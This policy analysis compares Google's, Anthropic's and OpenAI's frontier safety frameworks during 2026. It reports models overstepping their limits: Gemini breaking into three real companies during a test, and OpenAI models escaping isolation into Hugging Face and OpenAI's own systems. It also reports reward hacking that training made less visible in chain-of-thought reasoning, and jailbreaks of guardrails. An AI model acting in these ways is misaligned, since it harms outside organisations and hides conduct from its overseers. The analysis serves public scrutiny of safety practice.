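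Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini had mistaken the three websites for part of the authorised test, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said the model stopped once it identified the systems as belonging to real companies, and that it did no damage. Kerns (2026) adds in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini reportedly took no information.

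Google does not regard the episode as misalignment. That view is defensible because Gemini was doing what the testers had asked, but to the wrong targets. However, clients expect a human security tester to find out who owns a system before breaking into it, and Gemini seems to have found out afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged similar break-ins by its Claude models to be misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Gemini may have behaved better than Claude, but to check that, outsiders would need the test transcripts, which would show how many warning signs Gemini went past before it stopped.

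It is also not entirely clear who was to blame. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes the incident to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner, Irregular, which has accepted that human error caused the clash of names. However, a source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI developers had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Tests of this kind typically have internet access, so each side could have had a different idea of what the model could reach. Google supplied the model and could have insisted on a clear answer before the test began.

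### Seven weeks without a public statement

TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* describes a delay of months before Google confirmed the break-ins. Google confirmed them four months after they happened, but Irregular says it notified the developers in late July. If Google first learned of them then, it kept quiet for about seven weeks.

Other companies disclosed their incidents sooner. Anthropic began on 30 July, and Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company, CNN reported at the time. By mid-September, Google was one of the few large developers that had not disclosed a case, according to Sabin.

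Google could argue that it told the people who needed to know. Adkins said the company had "ensured the three entities were made aware" and had worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Those were the most urgent steps, and a public announcement would not have helped the three companies much. But it might have helped other organisations that run hacking tests on AI models, because they could have checked their own set-ups for the same two mistakes.

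Unless Irregular or Google noticed the break-ins before late July, the three companies could have gone about two months without knowing that a stranger could log in to their systems.

### Why the framework did not apply

Version 3.1 of the framework had been in force for a few weeks when the break-ins happened. Google DeepMind wrote it to address severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of frontier models, and the three break-ins, which did no damage, were far less serious than those risks.

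The framework's categories don't fit the break-ins either. It treats misuse as the work of threat actors who use a deployed model or steal one, but no threat actor was involved here. Its threshold for loss of control depends on whether a model can evade oversight, which Gemini didn't need to do because Irregular had left the connection open.

This points to a weakness in any framework built on capability thresholds. Such a framework assumes that danger grows with a model's abilities, so its strictest rules start when a model can do something new. Gemini got into these companies with basic techniques that earlier models could probably have managed. The techniques were harmful because Gemini had access to real systems. A developer could keep every model below its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and still have accidents like this one.

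More realistic tests also make the problem worse, because the tools and computing time they require let a model do more damage if it gets out. The framework's thresholds and acceptance rules set no standard for containing a model during a test and no deadline for telling the public when containment fails. Irregular says it has fixed the known faults and added safeguards. That may prevent a repeat at Irregular, but Google uses several outside testers.

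### Gemini 4 Argon, for defenders first

On 30 September, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, introduced the new model as one for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". The news agency AFP, in a report carried by Digital Journal, instead described Google as withholding its most powerful model from the public for now.

The first users were security specialists in the Fairwind Program, Google's scheme for giving vetted organisations access to models it considers sensitive. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that they received Argon without its cyber guardrails. Removing the guardrails for this group makes sense because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, so a model that refuses to help attackers will often refuse defenders too. Google said Argon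 had already found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use around the world.

It also meant trusting outsiders with an unguarded model less than two weeks after Google confirmed that a trusted partner had let Gemini onto the open internet. The defenders are not running the same kind of test, and many of them protect large networks for a living. But vetting can only establish that people are competent and mean well, and Irregular would presumably have passed it.

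Google planned to widen access in stages. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that developers, businesses and consumers would get the model later. Kanchwala wrote in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that customers who pay to build on Google's models and subscribers to AI Ultra, its top consumer plan, would come first, but Google gave no date for a general launch. Schenck (2026) understood, in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, that Google would expand access once it was convinced the model was robust enough.

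That took 13 days. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu's second *Gemini 4 Argon* post (2026) announced that the model was open to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (Oberoi, 2026) explains that consumers who subscribed to AI Ultra or the cheaper AI Pro could use it in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google Search.

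Thirteen days is a short head start for defenders. Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, has long given software makers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. Two weeks is enough to find many problems and fix the most urgent, but hospitals and other slow-moving organisations would still have been installing the repairs when the public got the model.

### What Google assessed

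Google was evidently most worried about hacking, since the version for defenders had different cyber guardrails. The restriction does not show whether Argon had reached the cyber CCL. The lower alert threshold cannot explain the restriction either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had all reached that threshold and Google released each without a defenders-only stage. So either Argon was considerably better at hacking than those models, or Google had changed how it launches models.

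Google can release a model even if it reaches the CCL, so the safeguards matter as much as the threshold. In its safety report on Argon, Google DeepMind describes protections built in during training, checks that run while the model is answering, and monitoring and account enforcement after launch. It tested the misuse safeguards in two ways for both hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Coverage evaluations check whether the safeguards apply to the requests they are meant to stop, and robustness tests measure how well they withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them.

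The report also covers AI research. Gemini 3.1 Pro's high benchmark score had left Google needing other evidence, so for Argon it looked at its own research. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", although models were automating some parts of the work with people still involved. This is better evidence than a benchmark, and it matches the wording of the CCL, but staff may have been using a model for months before faster progress shows up in a company's research.

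Google deserves credit for publishing another result that is uncomfortable for it. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. To learn what happens when training puts pressure on that reasoning, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. At the start, the model's reasoning did not mention 11.2% of its reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. By the end, that share had risen to 36.4%. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while the vocabulary of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%.

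The model cheated more but mentioned it less in its reasoning. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so training pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. One small run can't show how far this applies to Argon, but it makes the framework's lack of a threshold for when reasoning monitoring fails look more serious.

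Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist, so the release decision could not take it into account.

The report also assesses whether Argon cheats, games its instructions or oversteps them. Google calls overstepping "overreach", and it is closer to what happened in May than anything in the framework's thresholds.

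### Why Google held the model back

The explanation most favorable to Google is that its safety process delayed a product. Google made a commercially valuable model wait and tied wider access to the model's robustness. It published the safety report on the day of the general launch, which is consistent with Google having spent the two weeks finishing its checks. But before those two weeks began, Google had already announced that the model was coming soon, and it published no test result that Argon had to achieve before wider release. The framework permits early access for trusted testers but does not require it, so Google could also have chosen a different course.

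Government pressure is plausible because Google's rivals had already faced it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June and later asked OpenAI to limit the release of another. Google had good reason to expect similar attention if it released a strong hacking model to everyone at once. These cases show that Google had a motive to restrict Argon, but they are not evidence that any official asked it to.

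The evidence that Google was following a competitor is stronger. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had said months earlier that it was not selling its Mythos model commercially, and had offered it to Project Glasswing, a consortium of large technology companies that would use it to find and repair vulnerabilities. Google chose the same kind of recipients for the same purpose. Copying a good precaution is not a fault, but if Google did so, the precaution came more from industry practice than from its own written rules, and Google could drop it when industry practice changes.

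Limited computing power would explain the later stages of the release better than the first. Argon can output up to a million tokens (pieces of text), which is expensive, and Google offered it to paying customers next. But a shortage of computing power would not explain why Google chose security specialists first or removed the guardrails for them. Google also put the model into a part of its search engine within two weeks, which suggests that capacity was not severely limited.

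The remaining possible explanation is marketing. Calling a model too powerful for the public makes it sound impressive, and the hospital vulnerability made a good story. Google also needed good publicity, because Gemini 3.5 Pro had been badly late, and Schenck notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models in the days before. By announcing Argon early, Google could advertise its benchmark scores while most people had no way of checking them. Riley (2026) put the restriction in the headline, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, as did several other outlets. The safety concern could still have been real, since a company can worry about a risk and also enjoy the publicity.

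Most likely, Google had a real concern about hacking, dealt with it in the way Anthropic had made familiar, and was happy to have the attention. It is hard to say how much the framework contributed. It gave Google tests to run and a report to write, but nothing public shows that it changed the launch date.

The next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, also went from selected defenders to general release in exactly 13 days, which supports this view. Two launches are not many, but the intervals would probably have differed if test results had decided the timing. The delay looks more like a standard stage in a launch plan. That could be good, because a routine delay is harder to skip under pressure than one that somebody has to argue for each time.

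Google's reporting on Carbon is harder to follow. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, dates Argon's card to 13 October, the day of that model's general launch. On 23 November, nearly two weeks after Carbon's general launch, the list had no entry for Carbon. It may have been out of date, as its newest entry was from 5 November, or Google may have published Carbon's results elsewhere. Google had been prompt before, as the list dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November 2025, the day that model came out.

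## Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause alone

Google's safety framework has no procedure for stopping work on a model. Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its competitors were doing. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with much narrower ones, arguing that a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. It has since held back a model and delayed training, though its policy did not require either.

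### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic defined levels of capability and matched each to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause both development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

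This promise was strict because it covered training. A company that promises only not to release a dangerous model can still build it and use it internally, and someone could steal it.

But Anthropic could always change the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, as Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He accepts that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was, in his words, "binding ourselves to the mast".

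The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that Anthropic had also loosened some of the surrounding rules. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its danger tests in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also let improvements to a trained model accumulate for six months, up from three, before requiring a new full assessment. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Two months later it decided that ASL-3 security, the level for models that could help with biological weapons, did not have to stop sophisticated insiders.

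Some of these changes were sensible. Anthropic found, for example, that the three-month schedule made teams test often at the expense of testing well. Throughout the changes, Anthropic kept its central promise to hold back a model without adequate protections.

### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February. The table compares the main terms, including later amendments.

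| Subject | 2023 to early 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic will not train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic promises to delay a model only in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals |
| Acceptable risk | Anthropic must keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever rivals do | Anthropic must report that risk, but may go ahead partly because rivals' models pose similar dangers |
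| Future safeguards | Required safeguards for each capability level | Public goals for Anthropic, and recommendations for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Overviews of its reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Outside review | Outside experts give input, and a third party checks procedure about once a year | The yearly check continues, and outsiders must also review certain Risk Reports |

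The two situations in the first row are narrow. In the first, Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and a long delay would use up that lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model or is close to having one can already make that argument. Anthropic will then delay as needed to match their safety.

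Neither promise applies when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing", a possibility it made explicit in April.

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if training normally becomes nine times more effective in a year, it would have to become about 81 times more effective. In July, Anthropic added that the second test is not met if AI tools only keep progress from slowing down.

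Anthropic wants this threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that it is hard to define. But a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon while falling well short of the threshold, so neither promise to delay would apply. For biology, Anthropic instead promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous answers, regardless of what its rivals do.

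Anthropic has turned many of its other safeguards into goals, which it lists in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and calls "not hard commitments". One is to keep complete logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. Anthropic says it will grade its progress openly and try not to lower a goal merely because it can't meet it. It also recommends stricter standards, such as security against well-resourced attackers once AI can automate research, but will not commit to following them alone. Google takes much the same position on its highest security level.

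In return, Anthropic has promised to publish more. In each Risk Report, it must estimate the risk left after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve the report. The company must also compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to seek regulation. Google's marginal-risk clause has no comparable approval rule.

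Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive an almost complete copy, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Since late April the Trust can also demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Some scrutiny has not been compulsory. METR questioned the methods behind a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in October in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

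Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, but none of the revisions restored its promise to pause alone. As of 2 December 2026, the newest version Anthropic listed was 3.4, from July.

### Would a lone pause make anyone safer?

Anthropic defends the withdrawal by describing a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so one company's restraint may not reduce it. If careful companies stop while others carry on, Anthropic says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful companies would also lose access to the most advanced models, which they need for safety research.

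To see how strong this argument is, suppose firms A and B are both close to building a dangerous model, and each can pause or continue. The invented scores below combine each firm's profits with its own interest in avoiding a disaster. Firm A's score comes first, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A scores one more point by continuing than by pausing, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both continue and score 1 each, though both would prefer to pause together and score 3 each.

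Now suppose A promises to pause no matter what. B can score 3 by pausing or 4 by continuing, so it continues. A's promise lowers its own score by one point and doesn't change B's decision.

A does better by promising to pause only if B does. A will then do whatever B does, so B scores 3 by pausing and 1 by continuing. B should therefore pause, provided it believes A. This is a point in favour of the new policy, because Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors works in a similar way.

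Once B has paused, however, A would gain by breaking its word. If B thinks A will keep its promise with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* to B on average, while continuing is worth 1, so B will pause only if *p* is more than one third. Conditional promises therefore depend partly on trust, and Anthropic has lost some of it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with openly admitting that it would not keep its old promises, but argues that people had relied on them and that breaking them made future coordination harder, both between AI companies and with governments.

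The scores also omit the chance of a catastrophe, which matters most to everyone else. Suppose that chance is 8% if A stops and B continues alone. If A continues as well, its own models add 3 percentage points. A may reduce the danger from B by publishing safety methods that B adopts, but it may also increase that danger by making B hurry. If the safety methods subtract 5 points and B's hurrying adds 1, the total is 7%, and A was right to continue. If B's hurrying adds 3 points instead, the total is 9%, and A should have stopped.

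In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy good safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. But his evidence that rivals copy safety practices is his own experience as an insider, and he doesn't estimate how much being ahead speeds up the field.

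Amodei's account also weakens the case against pausing. If rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, they may also copy its decision to loosen its rules. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* calls this a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development puts more pressure on commitments. Amodei also writes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. A company that paused and fell to second place would therefore lose only some of its influence.

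The main objection to the new policy is that Anthropic has kept its promise only for the easy cases. A company loses fairly little by pausing if it has a big lead or if its competitors are all being careful too. A promise is most useful when breaking it is tempting, and the temptation is greatest in a close race with a careless rival, which is the case Anthropic left out. Anthropic also changed the policy in advance, writing that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

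Anthropic could answer that it would not have kept the old promise in such a race either, since the policy always let it reconsider. Admitting this in advance is more honest than waiting for the crisis. But in that case the 2023 promise was much weaker than it seemed, and Anthropic benefited from the impression it gave.

The argument against pausing alone is convincing for a pause with no end date but weaker for a short one. In the example, A loses one point by pausing alone for one round, because it scores 0 instead of 1. If B then joins for the next five rounds, A gains two points in each, or ten in total. A trial pause is therefore worthwhile if the chance that B follows is greater than one in ten, as long as A can return to the race without lasting damage. Anthropic could have retained a promise of this kind, for example to pause for a fixed period and publicly invite its competitors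 to do the same.

AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports a different criticism from Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist. She thinks Anthropic's policy has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harm. Criminals have already used Claude to commit fraud and to steal Mexican government data. She thinks Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety", so the loss of the pause promise matters less to her than to people who worry mainly about catastrophe.

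### "Not a safe AI company"

The change became a public issue again when Anthropic sold shares on the stock market. On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that suited it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

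According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the center added in its own announcement that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. The center also criticised Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause alone.

The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*.

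The signatories were an unusual coalition that included leaders of PauseAI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the members "disagree on almost everything" but all saw danger in a company that believes its own dominance serves the greater good. Their differing views make it hard to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction. But people who want opposite things from Anthropic can't agree on what it should do instead, and the statement doesn't demand an alternative. A few signatories also run or helped found other AI companies.

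Anthropic did weaken its pledges, as charged, but it didn't do so quietly in February. It announced and explained that rewrite and published the old versions alongside the new one. The charge that Anthropic is racing is harder to judge because it depends on what the company would have to do to stop. In October Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety rules, pointed to deals for $500 billion in computing power and to Anthropic's claim that Claude now leads 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business.

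Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly, but it had already responded to most of these complaints. In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson told City AM that Anthropic had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). The company also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM described as setting out when to slow development, though that description fits the 2023 policy better than the current one.

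Amodei's reply to Calvin was more substantial. He defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility and listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strong biological safeguards, the delay of its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. He could also cite the dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's other examples better. One was Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place", which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's later footnote.

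Nate Soares, who signed the statement, challenges the underlying argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He argues that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because they expect to do it more safely than others must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to make this necessary. By that standard, Anthropic would have to put real effort into getting all developers to slow down, in addition to putting good safeguards on Claude. Soares doesn't claim to know whether expecting to be safer than others justifies building the technology in the first place.

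### What Anthropic held back

In April 2026, Anthropic decided to offer Mythos only to organisations that would use it to repair security flaws, which is good evidence that it can still show restraint. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said the company held Mythos back for four months.

In June Anthropic again gave the newest version, Mythos 5, only to organisations it had vetted. It offered everyone else Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra guardrails. If a user seemed to be planning something harmful, an older model would answer instead (Masnick, 2026). Anthropic withdrew both models within days, but only because of the government's export controls. The trigger was a jailbreak, which suggests that the guardrails were weaker than Anthropic had hoped.

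The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to limit Mythos. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not hacking. The policy does commit Anthropic to maintaining the biological safeguards on Claude, which is one of the few firm duties left in it.

Anthropic also went beyond its policy in September by giving outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The policy requires only the occasional reviews described above. Amodei says the evaluators have access like an employee's and have begun work. If they can speak freely, they may be a better check than the reviews, since they could notice a problem before Anthropic has written its own account of it.

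On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model because its safety and security measures weren't ready. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that training had been planned for November and would now start in January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was too slow. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) adds that the company will also try waiting 14 days before using a new model for research that makes AI more capable.

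This is very close to Anthropic's 2023 promise to hold off training until its safeguards were ready. Amodei presented the wait as voluntary, and he still calls a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Unlike in 2023, Anthropic now decides case by case, and outsiders can't tell how unready its safeguards would have to be before it waited again. They also can't check the condition for restarting, which is that Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress.

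The delay is also a small test of the argument for dropping the promise. If competitors use the six weeks to pull ahead, Anthropic will have a better case that pausing alone is futile. The trial pause in the two-firm example will look worthwhile if some of them slow down too. The first response was mildly encouraging, as OpenAI joined the call for guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

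## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework under pressure

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still calls for a halt to development if a model reaches the most dangerous level before OpenAI has worked out how to protect it, the kind of rule that Anthropic gave up. In August 2026 a model called Astra came close enough to that level to test the rule. OpenAI slowed Astra's development, then released it within a month. OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training twice that year, largely in response to accidents for which the framework does not require a halt.

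### The High and Critical levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | High: the model can | Required at High | Critical: the model can |
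|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Help someone with basic training create a known threat | Strong security; protection against misuse before outside release | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or make one without human help using connected equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting important software flaws | The same, plus protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
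| Self-improvement | Help as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Strong security | Fully automate AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It can end the halt by writing these down, but it must also put adequate protections in place while it is still developing a Critical model, even if it never plans to release it.

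The framework does not set a standard for safeguards at the Critical level. Its examples of safeguards are for the High level, and OpenAI wrote only that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level.

OpenAI staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior employees, which judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

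The 2025 revision also narrowed the list of dangers. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics. It also dropped persuasion, arguing that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide solutions. Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

In the same revision, OpenAI added a marginal-risk clause similar to Google's. When it published the framework, OpenAI said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the sentence drew immediate criticism.

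OpenAI attached several conditions. It must rigorously confirm that a rival has done this and judge that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

The duty to announce a change is valuable because it gives critics a specific decision to examine. The comparison with the rival is a weak limit, though. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still have more than the rival, and if the rival then cut further, OpenAI could follow. The condition on overall risk ought to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, and it would do so just when it could argue that the rival had already created most of the danger.

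Another passage lets OpenAI take rivals' models into account without meeting any of these conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. A careless release elsewhere could therefore make OpenAI's own model look less risky, and OpenAI would not have to formally adjust its requirements or tell anyone.

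In its announcements about Astra in August and September 2026, OpenAI defended the release by pointing to its own safeguards and did not rely on the clause.

### Does the text guarantee anything?

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what the framework lets people at OpenAI do. It grades each passage by whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands an action, where a demand is something nobody can work around. It finds that OpenAI requests tests in only three of the 24 categories in a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT, and demands none. It also argues that the framework encourages the release of models with "Medium" dangerous abilities, and allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous ones.

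Coggins and colleagues' point about the chief executive is well supported. OpenAI writes that its leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation" (the SAG is its Safety Advisory Group). The chief executive or a delegate also appoints the group's members, controls the resources for carrying out the framework and may reject the group's advice. The board can overrule any of this, but the framework does not require it to review any particular decision. Coggins and colleagues' further claim that the chief executive helps lead the board committee is out of date. They cite an announcement from May 2024, and Sam Altman left the committee later that year.

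The claim that OpenAI demands nothing is less convincing. It rests partly on the framework being only a PDF file, which is true of every voluntary commitment, strict or loose. Much of the wording is firm. Every covered model "undergoes" automated tests before release. For High models, OpenAI lists specific security practices that it "will require" and that an auditor could check, including multi-factor authentication, independent audits and staff on call around the clock.

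The critique is right, however, about protection against misuse. OpenAI lists refusal training, monitoring and identity checks only as examples, and warns readers not to treat the list as definitive. It could leave out any one of them and still comply if its leadership judged the remaining risk small enough. The same is true of the safeguards against a model that misbehaves on its own.

The complaint about "Medium" models seems unfair. OpenAI says it deleted that label because it had never affected how the company applied the framework. If so, the deletion did not loosen any requirements, although it did remove a public sign that a model was getting closer to High. It is also unsurprising that a document about sudden catastrophes leaves out most of the MIT catalogue, which includes risks such as unequal performance across groups and the declining quality of jobs.

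On this reading, what OpenAI does with a very dangerous model depends heavily on what its leaders decide, and they faced that decision in the summer of 2026.

### The warning about Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also broke into four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, but that they got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems.

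Astra, which was still in development, was not involved in this. But on 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning wherever the model acted as an agent, and said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test it.

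OpenAI presented these steps as the framework in action, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. That is largely correct, because the framework calls for additional protection during development once OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical, so OpenAI could not properly have waited for a final rating.

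It is less clear whether OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra. The framework calls for a complete halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, but OpenAI let some work continue under its new requirements. It was evidently still writing them, because on 18 August it said it had defined them over the preceding weeks. OpenAI could answer that the halt applies only to a model that has reached the Critical level, and that on 7 August it only could not rule this out. The framework's wording supports that answer. But under that reading, the strictest rule does not apply while OpenAI is unsure how capable its model is.

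### The pause announced on 18 August

In its next announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. It said it had needed time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools.

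OpenAI improvised this pause. Its framework has no rule for stopping training after an accident. If safeguards turn out not to work as expected, OpenAI commits only to checking the evidence and reviewing whether they are sufficient. In the cybersecurity section, OpenAI warns that a model able to get around isolation and monitoring could undermine its ability to control every other risk, but it attached no stopping rule to that warning. In August it conceded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

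The pause was limited, since smaller training runs and tests continued and OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. The new monitoring may be stronger evidence than the pause that OpenAI was serious. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. That expense continues, whereas a company can partly make up for a two-week delay by working faster afterwards.

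The announcement also came during a dispute over whether OpenAI still had a preparedness team. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says it remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Disbanding the team would not have broken the framework, which sets no minimum number of staff and leaves decisions about resources to the chief executive.

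### Astra's rating and release

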